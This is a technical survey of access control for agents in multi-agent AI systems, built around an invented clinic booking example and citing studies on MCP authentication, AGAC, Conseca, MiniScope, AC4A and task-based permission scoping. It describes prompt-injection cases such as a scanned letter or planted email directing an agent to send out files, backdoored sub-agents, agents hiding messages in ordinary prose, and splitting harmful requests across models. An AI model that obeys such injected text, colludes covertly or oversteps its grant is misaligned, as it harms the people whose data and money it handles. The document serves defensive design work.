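# Security and Privacy Controls for Individual Agents and Sub-tasks in Multi-Agent AI Systems

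## What has to be controlled, and against whom

A multi-agent AI system divides a job among several agents. Each agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and can call tools or other agents. People use these systems to book travel, manage calendars, do research and negotiate purchases, and the agents sometimes belong to different organisations. Security and privacy controls determine what each agent may do, see and pass on. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines privacy as the ability of a person or organisation to determine whether, when and to whom their information is released. It defines security as the techniques that control who may use or change a computer or the information in it. Under these definitions, privacy is a goal that systems achieve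 largely through security techniques.

### Agents, sub-tasks and the authority they carry

In an invented example, a clinic needs a hospital appointment for a patient with chest pain. A coordinating agent at the clinic splits the job into sub-tasks, each with its own purpose, inputs and expected result, and assigns each one to an agent. The records agent reads the patient's file and writes a short referral. The booking agent uses the referral to arrange a date with a scheduling agent that the hospital runs. The agents call tools (the records database, the clinic's calendar, a mail service), and each tool accepts any caller that presents the right credential, such as a password, a key or a signed token.

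Two protocols standardise these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting applications built on language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client inside the application finds and calls them. The server can run on the same machine as the client or be reached over the internet. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released with industry partners in 2025, lets agents from different vendors find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a description that other agents use to find it, connect to it and check its identity.

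The patient, the doctor, the clinic and every agent in this story are principals. A principal is whatever can hold permissions and pass them on, and Saltzer and Schroeder call it the "unit of accountability". Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, separate four further words that are easy to run together:

- Authority is everything a principal may reach and bring about, including effects that arrive through tools and other agents.
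- A permission is one allowed operation, such as reading one file.
- A grant hands part of a user's authority to an agent, for a task and under conditions.
- An approval is a person's explicit yes to one sensitive step.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), most deployed systems let agents use the credentials of a human or a shared service account without making this grant. In the clinic, the database log would then show that the doctor opened the file when one of three agents did, and nobody could establish which.

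### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two rules from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, excerpted in *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), underlie almost everything that follows. Least privilege means that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens an investigation because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". For agents, this requires an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that checks each protected action and can refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that a system that stores the result of an earlier check to save time must update it whenever someone's authority changes.

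Both rules are harder to apply when the program is an agent. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) attributes the difficulty to who decides what the program requests. A programmer fixes ordinary software's requests in advance, so one can work out the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its requests as it runs. To draft a report, it might process records on the clinic's own machine or send them to a hosted analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still too broad, because the agent could have drafted the report without disclosing the records.

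A related problem with mediation is that checking the name of a call can miss its effect. Permission to send mail, for example, doesn't specify which mail may be sent or to whom. Zhou and Zhang follow one report across four boundaries (reading the records, using a hosted processor, delegating a review, and sending the result) and find that each needs a separate decision, so permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

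### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about what goes wrong when a program acts for somebody else. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

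No part of the system had malfunctioned. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Checking for the billing file's name fails because other files in the directory are also sensitive, and checking for the directory fails because some users have good reason to write there. The staff added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

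Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user hands over a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it and so cannot start the attack.

An agent that holds a user's credential is also a deputy, and Wei and Xiong point out that its judgement is generated by a language model. Suppose the clinic's booking agent can read the records database, and the hospital's scheduling agent replies that it needs the full patient history to confirm the slot. The booking agent fetches the history and sends it. The database and the mail service both accept the agent's valid credential, so the patient's whole file leaves the clinic. A2A does not prevent this by itself. Wei and Xiong note that a signed agent card establishes who a peer claims to be, but not how much authority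 the other side delegates to it.

### What "granular" and "verifiable" mean

Granularity is about how small a thing one rule can govern. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was an airline, where a reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for named passengers but only the boarding staff may print the passenger list. The clinic needs rules at five sizes:

- per agent: the records agent may open the database and the booking agent may not
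- per sub-task: the records agent may open it for this referral, and not for next week's billing run
- per operation: it may read the file but not alter it
- per data item: it may read the cardiac history but not the psychiatric notes
- per recipient: the referral may go to this hospital's cardiology department and not to an insurer

Unlike the other rules, the rule about recipients governs data after an agent has read it with permission. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and found that the few systems that tried it were incomplete. The current attempt uses information-flow labels, which travel with data and record who may receive it.

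Whether a control can be verified depends on who is checking it. The clinic's operator has the code, the settings and the logs, and can try a forbidden action to see if the enforcement point refuses it. The patient has much less to go on. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, under which security must not depend on keeping the mechanism secret, was partly meant for such people, because it let a sceptical user examine the system and "convince himself" that it was adequate. The hospital is in the worst position, since it should see neither the clinic's code nor its other patients' data. It needs evidence it can check without seeing either, such as remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which code a distant machine is running.

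A system can meet one of these demands without the other. A clinic could enforce good rules at all five sizes without giving the hospital any way to verify it. It could also prove to anyone which software it runs, even if that software lets every agent read everything. Even the operator's check has a limit, because the aim is to prevent all unauthorised use, and Saltzer and Schroeder observed that proving this means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat.

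### Five adversaries

A threat model specifies who might attack, what they can do, and which guarantees should still hold. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted the harms into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and denial of use. They warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which is close to the normal case with agents.

An injected agent is one whose software is sound but which has taken instructions from hostile text, an attack called prompt injection. For example, the records agent opens a scanned letter containing the line "also send this file to the following address" and treats it as an instruction. Wei and Xiong classify this as data being used as authority, which puts the remedy in the authorisation layer, rather than as a weakness of the model, the usual classification. Their framing seems more useful to a designer, who can do little about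 the model.

A thief with a stolen credential can call the database directly, even if every agent is behaving correctly. Rules enforced only in the clinic's agent software don't run on those calls.

A compromised sub-agent is worse than an injected one, because the attacker controls the program itself. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a useful-looking model from an open repository that carries a hidden backdoor. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues adopt the standard assumption in security that a single adversary controls all compromised agents.

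The remaining two adversaries are in the other organisation. One is a curious partner that follows the protocol exactly and keeps everything it receives. It may infer a good deal more from the department, the urgency and the dates the patient declined. The other is a dishonest partner that promises deletion but keeps the data, misstates what software it runs, or invents availability. Ko and colleagues stress that agents with separate owners may withhold or manipulate information for their owners' benefit, and that often there is no authority both sides trust, even to verify identities.

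No single kind of control covers all five.

| Kind of control | Adversaries it addresses | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and short-lived credentials | Stolen credential | An injected agent presents genuine credentials |
| Narrow grants for each sub-task | Injected agent, stolen credential, compromised sub-agent | Limits the damage without preventing the attack |
| Enforcement points | Injected agent, compromised sub-agent; a stolen credential too, if the service itself does the checking | Harm done through allowed actions |
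| Information-flow labels | Injected agent, compromised sub-agent | The edge of the system that honours the labels |
| Limits on what agents disclose | Curious partner; also reduces what a dishonest partner can misuse | Cannot expose a lie |
| Attestation and cryptographic proof | Dishonest partner | Cannot show that the partner's data were true at the source |

### The starting point in 2026

The control in the top row of that table is the oldest and best understood, but a large part of deployed systems lack it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched two internet-scanning services for traces of MCP and collected 28,715 candidate addresses. It then sent each address the protocol's opening handshake and kept the 7,973 that answered as live servers. A manual review of 100 of these found one false positive.

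| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, the web's standard for delegated access | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who can reach a server in the top row can call its tools. The potential harm depends on what those tools can access. Most of the open servers that the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, put online by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Servers are probably left open partly because the first MCP specification did not require authentication. The requirement to use OAuth for remote servers came in March 2025.

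The servers with OAuth did not do well either. All 119 that the team could test end to end had at least one flaw. However, the sample probably leaves out the better-defended servers, because the team started with 1,118 candidates and excluded, among others, 316 that it could not access because of strict enterprise controls.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), a smaller survey, similarly reports authentication deficiencies in 380 of 414 servers audited in July 2026. However, it found its servers through different sources, and a deficiency does not necessarily mean that a server allows access without authentication. The population also changes quickly, as 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run were missing from the next, within three days.

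### Why securing each agent does not secure the system

Even if the clinic fixes all of this and every agent passes a careful inspection, the system can still be unsafe. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional" because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. They cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, who tried to get vulnerable code from two language models. One was capable but refused harmful requests, and the other was weak but would comply with anything. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the job and sent each piece to the model that would do it, they succeeded 43% of the time.

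Permissions combine in the same way. Reading a file and writing to an outside address may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other can leak the file's contents. Limits on quantity also fail when they are set separately for each agent. In Wei and Xiong's example, two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two in total.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns the point into a small proof. Write down what an agent can do as a set of capabilities, and add rules of the form "whoever has everything in S can also get T". The closure of a set, cl(A), is what one ends up with after applying the rules until nothing new appears. Now let *u* be "read the patient's file", *v* be "send messages outside the clinic" and *f* be the forbidden result, "disclose the file", with the single rule {*u*, *v*} → {*f*}. Then:

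- cl({*u*}) = {*u*}
- cl({*v*}) = {*v*}
- cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*}

An inspector who examines the two agents separately correctly finds that neither can reach *f* alone. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades, but the proof shows that better components would not be enough to prevent it. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use contained a step needing several capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, so the figure measures only how common the structure is.

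The same closure calculation does reveal *f* when it is run on the combined capabilities of all the agents, and it runs fast even on long lists of rules. Writing the rules down is harder, because agents pass each other free text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe how a summary written by an agent with access to sensitive records can carry their substance to an agent without that access, even when no attacker is involved. They also warn that colluding agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking prose, so even a complete transcript may not reveal them. They conclude that high-stakes systems may need limits on permissions, resources and shared state that cap the worst outcome whether or not anyone detects the attack. The clinic therefore needs a separate rule for the referral that passes from the records agent to the booking agent, however well it has secured the two agents.

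## Dividing the task and deciding what each part may do

### The clinic's sub-tasks

The clinic's coordinating agent hands out three sub-tasks. Besides the records agent's referral and the booking agent's appointment, there is now a text message to the patient, which a messaging agent sends. Before any of them starts, the clinic has to decide what each one may do. A reasonable set of limits looks like this:

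| Agent and sub-task | Data it may read | Effects allowed | Recipients | Count or spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent: run the job | The doctor's request; the status of each sub-task | Start the three sub-tasks below, within their limits | The clinic's three other agents | One job | 24 hours |
| Records agent: write the referral | This patient's cardiac history, medicines and allergies | Save a referral | The booking agent, once the doctor has approved the text | One referral | 1 hour |
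| Booking agent: arrange the date | The approved referral; the dates the patient can attend | Send the referral; book a slot | The hospital's cardiology scheduling agent | One booking; a deposit of up to €30 | 24 hours |
| Messaging agent: tell the patient | Date, time and place of the appointment; the patient's phone number | Send a text message | The patient's registered number | One message | 24 hours |

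The scheduling agent has no row because it belongs to the hospital, so the clinic cannot set its permissions. The clinic can control only what the booking agent sends to the scheduling agent.

This division separates access to sensitive data from exposure to outside messages, because the combination is dangerous. The records agent sees the most sensitive data and has no contact with anyone outside the clinic. The booking agent reads messages from another organisation, any of which could carry a prompt injection, so it gets the referral but not the file.

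The count column is easy to leave out. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of permissions limited to one task, mentions a pilot run in which an agent made a legitimate payment twice. The permissions specified the allowed action and resource but not how many times the agent could act, so the second payment also satisfied them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels for applying least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of the call, how much output goes back to the model, and the authority a sub-agent receives. The data column depends on the fourth level. If the database returns the whole file and relies on the records agent to ignore the psychiatric notes, the notes are already in the model's context, where an injected instruction can direct the agent to use them.

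### Why permissions should name effects

Many deployed systems would shorten the booking agent's row to "may use the mail tool and the booking tool". OAuth's units of permission, called scopes, are often about this broad. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) distinguishes permission for an operator, such as transferring money, from permission for one operation, such as transferring $100 to Bob. A user who wants to allow only that one transfer usually has to grant permission to transfer money in general.

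The narrower meaning can get lost even if somebody writes it down. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user approves sending a summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that covers sending mail in general. Each component applies its own rule correctly, yet when the agent addresses the summary to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential as valid and delivers the message.

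Wei and Xiong therefore define authority as a set of effects. An effect consists of an action, the resource it touches, any recipients and, where it matters, an amount. To compare a tool call with this set, the enforcement point needs an effect contract, which is a signed list of every effect the call could have. The contract for mailing the referral to cardiology lists one effect, disclosing the referral to cardiology. If the agent puts an insurer's address in the same call, the contract lists a different effect, which the grant doesn't cover, so the enforcement point refuses the call.

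Contracts can also protect against changes in a tool. If a mail service starts storing copies with another company but keeps the same name and arguments, a permission for the tool would still work. In Wei and Xiong's design, a contract is valid for only one version of a service, so the change blocks calls until somebody signs a new contract, provided that the service reports its new version accurately.

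Getting the contracts is the hard part. If a service cannot certify what each argument does, the contract has to list everything the mail tool could do. No sensible grant would allow all of that, so the enforcement point blocks the legitimate referral too. For closed third-party services, people would have to assemble contracts from documentation, program analysis and observed behaviour, and an omission could go unnoticed. Until good contracts exist, the clinic could get much of the benefit from a purpose-built tool that mails the approved referral to the cardiology department and accepts no other recipient.

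### How the plan changes what least privilege requires

Permissions that fit a plan exactly can still be too broad if another plan needs less. The booking agent, for example, could ask the hospital for free cardiology slots and compare them with the patient's dates itself, or it could send the scheduling agent the patient's whole calendar and let that agent choose. Only the second plan needs permission to disclose the calendar.

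Zhou and Zhang treat this as a search problem. Let *G* be the permissions available under the current grant, and let *A*(π) be the permissions that a plan π requires. The agent should first look for a plan with *A*(π) ⊆ *G* among those that reach the goal with acceptable quality. If it finds none, it should ask for a wider grant, offer a lesser result or ask the user to clarify. Sometimes the agent must explore before it can tell which plans are feasible, so Zhou and Zhang suggest a separate, limited permission for exploration. With it, the booking agent might ask which departments have slots this week without naming the patient.

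Agents don't reliably search this way on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have worked. It links this to agents getting no signal about privilege while they plan, since access controls act only when an agent calls a tool.

### The AGAC model

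Wei and Xiong's formal model is called AGAC, for Agentic Access Control. It has five "control planes", each of which answers one question about a job:

- grant: what authority did the principal give, for which task?
- plan: which effects will the agent's plan use?
- delegation: who else acts, and with how much of the authority?
- flow: where may the data go?
- state: is the authority still valid, and how much of it is left?

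A grant γ contains a set *C* of allowed effects. It also contains obligations that somebody must meet first (the doctor approves the referral), rules about which sources may settle open choices (the hospital's directory may supply the cardiology address), and conditions such as an expiry time. The model writes κ(*c*) for the effect contract of a call *c*, and σ for the record of what has happened so far. The predicate Permit(π, γ, σ) is true when all of the following hold:

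1. The effects of the whole plan π lie within *C*.
2. For every call *c* in the plan, κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*.
3. The obligations are met, and the labels on the data allow it to go where the plan sends it.
4. A shared ledger has enough of any limited quantity left, and reserves it for this call.

Delegation has no separate line in the test because it determines which grant the test uses. The first two conditions are redundant for a fixed plan, because the model defines the plan's effects as the union of its calls' contracts, but the system checks them at different times. It checks the first when it issues the grant and whenever the agent revises its plan. It checks the second again at each call, because the agent or the tool may have changed by then.

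Suppose the booking agent has the approved referral and calls the hospital's booking service. The contract lists one disclosure to cardiology and one booking, both of which are in *C*. The doctor has approved the text, and the ledger shows that the single booking is unused, so the booking is reserved and the call goes ahead. If a second copy of the booking agent tries the same call a moment later, the fourth condition fails because the booking is already reserved.

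Wei and Xiong prove five theorems about this test. The proofs are short, and the hypotheses carry most of the weight.

| Theorem | Hypothesis | How the clinic could violate the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation never adds authority | Every hand-over narrows the grant, and an enforcement point verifies the credential and applies the full test | A tool accepts the booking agent's credential without reading the limits in it |
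| Content in documents and messages cannot widen what the system permits | Grants and contracts arrive signed, on a channel separate from the data, and an enforcement point checks every call | The clinic's software treats an emailed request as an amendment to the grant |
| Every effect that occurs lies within the grant | Contracts omit no effect, and every effect passes an enforcement point | The mail service keeps a copy with a company that its contract omits |
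| Agents together never exceed a shared limit | The ledger checks and reserves in one indivisible step, stays available and recognises retries | A booking times out, the retry carries a new identifier, and the patient gets two slots |
| No restriction is lost between enforcement points | Translation from one protocol to another keeps every label and condition | The referral travels over A2A, which has no built-in field for "cardiology only" |

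Under the second theorem, hostile text can still determine which of the permitted effects happen. If the clinic's grant named two hospitals, an injected letter could steer the referral to the wrong one, and it could also make the agent stop without booking anything. The theorem limits the damage, but the limit is looser when the grant is broader.

Nobody has yet measured AGAC in operation. Wei and Xiong specify the model and an architecture for it, but they haven't validated their proposed metrics at scale or estimated the architecture's overhead. They also mapped 55 recent systems onto the five planes and found that none covers all five. The model is most useful as a list of the conditions that must hold before a clinic may rely on each guarantee.

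### Ways to derive the permissions

AGAC does not decide what to grant, so somebody still has to fill in the clinic's table for each new job. An over-grant gives a sub-task a permission it does not need, and an under-grant withholds one it does. Making the system stricter or looser may not simply trade one error for the other, because models can make both at once. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models omitted permissions that the job required while granting unused or sensitive ones.

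**Hand-written rules and role ceilings.** An expert can write the rules for each kind of job in advance. Software can enforce these rules exactly and other people can review them, but the expert has to foresee the job. A clinic that books cardiology appointments the same way every week can probably use a table like the one above as a template, while an assistant that takes arbitrary requests cannot. A role ceiling is a coarser rule that limits the permissions an agent in a given role may ever hold. For example, no booking agent may open the records database. A ceiling takes little effort to set up and no prompt can change it, but it treats all tasks within a role alike.

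**Policies from trusted context.** *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives only context that the developer trusts, such as the request itself, the date and the user's known email addresses. It does not receive the bodies of emails. Ordinary software then enforces the policy. In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail from her account to addresses at her company with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it to delete anything.

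Tsai and Bagdasarian tried this on 20 office tasks, with five runs of each setup:

| Policy | Tasks completed (average of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows all but deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
| Fixed, blocks every change | 0.0 | Yes |

To test for inappropriate actions, the researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The result is promising, but the test was small and hand-made. The design is also limited because a model that never sees the untrusted data cannot predict what the data will require, as when a user tells the agent to do whatever the manager's email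 asks. At the clinic, the agent might learn from the referral that the patient needs an interpreter, but no policy written beforehand would let it book one.

**Selection from a plan.** Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the calls that the agent intends to make. Their software looks for the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them all:

- minimise the sum of cost(*v*) over the chosen scopes *v*
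- subject to: at least one chosen scope covers each call

Each scope is scored by the number of calls it would allow, and lower is better. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the best set, because several scopes can cover the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are covered by several scopes. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes, proprietary models found the best set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%.

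The permissions with the lowest cost need not be the least harmful. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose between permissions and does not discuss whether the answer is unique. Suppose the booking agent could do its job with access to either one patient's full record or every patient's appointment times. Neither permission contains the other, so least privilege alone does not determine which to grant. Counting calls would decide it, but for reasons that have little to do with privacy, so the clinic would do better to set the costs itself.

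MiniScope also treats both the agent and its plan as untrusted, so it relies on the user as the safeguard. If instructions injected through an email add a deletion to the plan, the software computes the smallest set of scopes that includes deletion and asks the user to approve it. It offers no protection within a scope the user has already granted.

**Matching tasks to scopes.** El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, check the agent's requests against the user's original words. A trusted proxy captures the request before it reaches the agent. When the agent asks for permissions, the authorisation server has a language model judge, for each tool, whether it suits the request. On generated tasks for real MCP servers, the results depended heavily on how many tools a task needed:

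| Tools needed | Share of needed tools approved | Share of approved tools that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 82% | 89% |
| 3 | 57% | 81% |

On a second dataset, where tasks tend to read like lists of actions, the matcher approved 86% of the needed tools even when each task needed three. El Helou and colleagues attribute the gap to wording, since their own tasks only implied which tools were needed. A coordinating agent that writes explicit sub-task descriptions should therefore cause fewer under-grants.

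**Resource-level permissions.** *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) offers a better way to express permissions but leaves open who chooses them. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and a permission pairs a place in the tree with an action such as read, write or create. For every call, a function supplied by the application uses the arguments to determine which permissions suffice. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those it needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent needs access to January and February but has it only for January, AC4A refuses the call and can tell the user that access to February is missing.

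In AC4A's flight-booking demonstration, an agent with read access to the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or create events in June. It could search flights, but it needed a separate permission to book flight DL 1847 specifically, and another to read the credit card. The same permissions worked when the agent used a web browser, because AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw it. These case studies do not report failure rates.

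The clinic could use such a tree to separate cardiac history from psychiatric notes, but it could not fill in its whole table. AC4A cannot directly express conditions on amounts, such as "a deposit of up to €30", and its permissions last until somebody removes them. Someone also has to write and update the mappings, which Sharma and Grossman consider the main practical limitation. On web pages, an element without a mapping stays visible, so forgetting a mapping exposes data.

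**Letting the coordinating agent choose.** *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a coordinating agent to set narrower limits for its sub-agents. In its case study, the coordinating agent has to decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal texts justify a boundary change, and it delegates each kind of material to a different analyst sub-agent. The trained agent gave each analyst fewer tools and access to less of the workspace than the untrained one did, and the task still succeeded. This approach suits multi-agent systems well because the agent setting the limits also decided what each sub-task is for. But a coordinating agent compromised by prompt injection would also be setting the limits, so the clinic would still want a fixed upper limit on the permissions that agent can grant.

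**Asking the user.** Zhu and colleagues describe tools that ask the user for permission before every call, only before risky ones, once at the start, or never. Frequent questions quickly become less useful. One vendor, cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably fine, but a user who nearly always clicks "yes" may not notice a bad one. MiniScope reduces the number of questions by letting users grant permissions for a session or permanently, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use it still asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

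AC4A offers four responses to a refused call: ask the user, look for a workaround, have a language model propose the missing permission for approval, or have the model grant it automatically. Sharma and Grossman call the last mode "YOLO" and say it provides no security beyond a log. Wei and Xiong would require fresh human approval for irreversible effects, such as disclosures and payments, and let standing permissions cover the rest. Under that rule, the doctor must approve the referral before it leaves the clinic, while a standing permission covers the search for free slots.

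These methods also differ in what an attacker has to tamper with.

| Method | Permissions come from | An attacker has to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, role ceilings | An administrator | The administrator or the stored rules |
| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Something the developer wrongly trusted |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan, then the user | The plan and the user's answer |
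| Task-to-scope matching | The request and the tool descriptions | Either of those texts |
| AC4A | Whoever sets them; the application maps calls to resources | The person or model that sets them, or the mapping |
| Choice by the coordinating agent | A trained model | Anything that model reads |
| Asking | The user | The user's attention |

### What happened when Noyan combined three layers

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a combination of these methods and reported both kinds of error. The design comes from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, and has three layers: a role ceiling for each department, a classifier that predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs, and rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending email outside the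 company. Departments whose work requires these combinations are given exceptions.

The dataset contains 600 task prompts for an invented company with six departments. Each prompt is labeled with the minimum set of permissions it needs, out of 15, and independent experts agreed almost completely with the labels. Noyan trained the classifier, a fairly small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 prompts and tested it on the other 100. Each permission is assigned points according to its risk. Four permissions count 3 points each, eight count 2 and three count 1, so an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of 31 points. The main metric is the share of those points that each layer removes.

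| Layers in use | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

Setting permissions by task instead of by role thus removed about three times as much exposure. Noyan argues that this was impractical for human staff because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as text that software can read in milliseconds. The argument seems right, and the classifier took only about fourteen minutes to train on one modest graphics processor.

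The exposure figure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The last 0.2 points in the table, for example, come from two tasks on which the role ceiling removed something necessary. A better sign of quality is that only about 0.5 of the 4.9 points per task that the classifier left in place were unnecessary.

Under-grants are the serious problem. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that are correct, averaged over the 15 types) had to be at least 0.90. No configuration met both. The recommended one had a precision of 0.915 but left 21% of tasks without a needed permission. Stricter thresholds raised precision to 0.941 but also raised that share to 27%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial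 model given six examples, under-granted only 11% of tasks at comparable settings, but it gave 42% of tasks a permission they did not need, compared with 23% for the small classifier.

A fixed list of allowed recipients for external email helped more than any change of threshold, reducing failures to 18% and raising precision to 0.940. Noyan concludes that the permissions are too coarse for any classifier to do much better. A single permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive tables, accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk.

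The combination rules added nothing while the classifier worked. Noyan also tested them with the classifier switched off, as if an attacker had bypassed it. In three departments, the rules then removed 11.5–13.6% of the exposure but blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair, but the role ceiling contained both, and the rule removed the one the task needed before it began. Noyan recommends applying such rules during execution instead, when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other.

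All 600 prompts describe legitimate work, so these figures do not measure how the system behaves under attack. The classifier relies on the task description, and Noyan acknowledges that it will grant too many permissions if an attacker poisons that text. This matters more with several agents, because the coordinating agent writes the descriptions after reading other material. Suppose a scanned letter leads it to ask the records agent to "prepare the complete file for external review". The classifier would treat this as an ordinary task and grant access to both the complete file and external mail. The role ceiling would limit the harm, so it is worth keeping even though it added almost nothing on normal tasks. The clinic could also give the classifier the doctor's own request, or a fixed template for each sub-task.

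### How finely to divide

A job succeeds only if each of its sub-tasks gets the permissions it needs. If each sub-task does so with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the probability that all *n* do is *p*ⁿ. With Noyan's 79%, the clinic's three delegated sub-tasks would all get the permissions they need about 49% of the time. If the clinic split them into five, by separating reading the file from writing the referral and finding a slot from booking it, the figure would fall to 0.79⁵, or about 31%. With a classifier that just met Noyan's standard of 10%, it would be 59% for five sub-tasks. To reach 90%, each of the five would have to get the permissions it needs about 98% of the time.

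The errors may not be independent. If one vague request caused all of them, they would tend to occur together, and up to 79% of jobs could have no errors. Results from El Helou and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect. For tasks with three tools, their matcher approved 57% of the needed tools, so if errors were independent, about 19% of tasks (0.57³) would get all three. They report a combined false negative rate of 0.78, which appears to mean that 22% of tasks got all three, close to what independence predicts.

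When an agent is granted too few permissions, it can also ask a person for the missing one instead of abandoning the job. With five sub-tasks and a 21% error rate, someone would get about one request per job on average. A clinic with a few referrals a day can tolerate this, but at a larger scale people would get into the habit of approving everything.

But the calculation assumes that small sub-tasks are as error-prone as large ones, and they probably aren't. El Helou and colleagues' matcher approved 99% of the needed tools on tasks with one tool. If the clinic could replace a three-tool task with three such tasks, all three would get their permissions about 97% of the time, compared with 22% for the undivided task. The comparison is rough, because El Helou and colleagues generated their one-tool tasks separately instead of splitting larger ones. If an undivided task succeeds 79% of the time,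 dividing it into five doesn't lower the overall success rate as long as each part succeeds at least about 95% of the time (the fifth root of 79%). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that the division can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader slice than the user intended. It recommends measuring false refusals along with blocked attacks.

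Using more agents does not necessarily improve security, because permissions that are harmless separately can become harmful when combined across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations at the design stage to find where an approval step or a redesign is needed. Dividing a task can also weaken limits on spending. Wei and Xiong point out that someone who splits a goal into *n* tasks, each with a budget of *B*, can spend *nB* unless the system also keeps a total for the principal behind them.

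Dividing a task is worthwhile if it separates a dangerous combination of capabilities and if what passes between the parts is small enough to check. The split between the clinic's records agent and booking agent meets both conditions, because it separates access to the patient's file from outside contact, and only a short referral passes between them. Having one agent summarise the file and another polish the summary would meet neither condition. It would add another agent that reads medical data and that might be given too little access to do its job.

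Dividing the permission is sometimes better than dividing the task. Noyan proposes splitting the database permission by the sensitivity of the data, and the clinic could likewise have separate permissions for cardiac history and psychiatric notes. The records agent's sub-task would stay whole, and the most harmful over-grant would become easier to avoid. Noyan has not yet tested this, and the classifier could also miss more permissions if the list were longer.

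## Passing authority from one agent to the next

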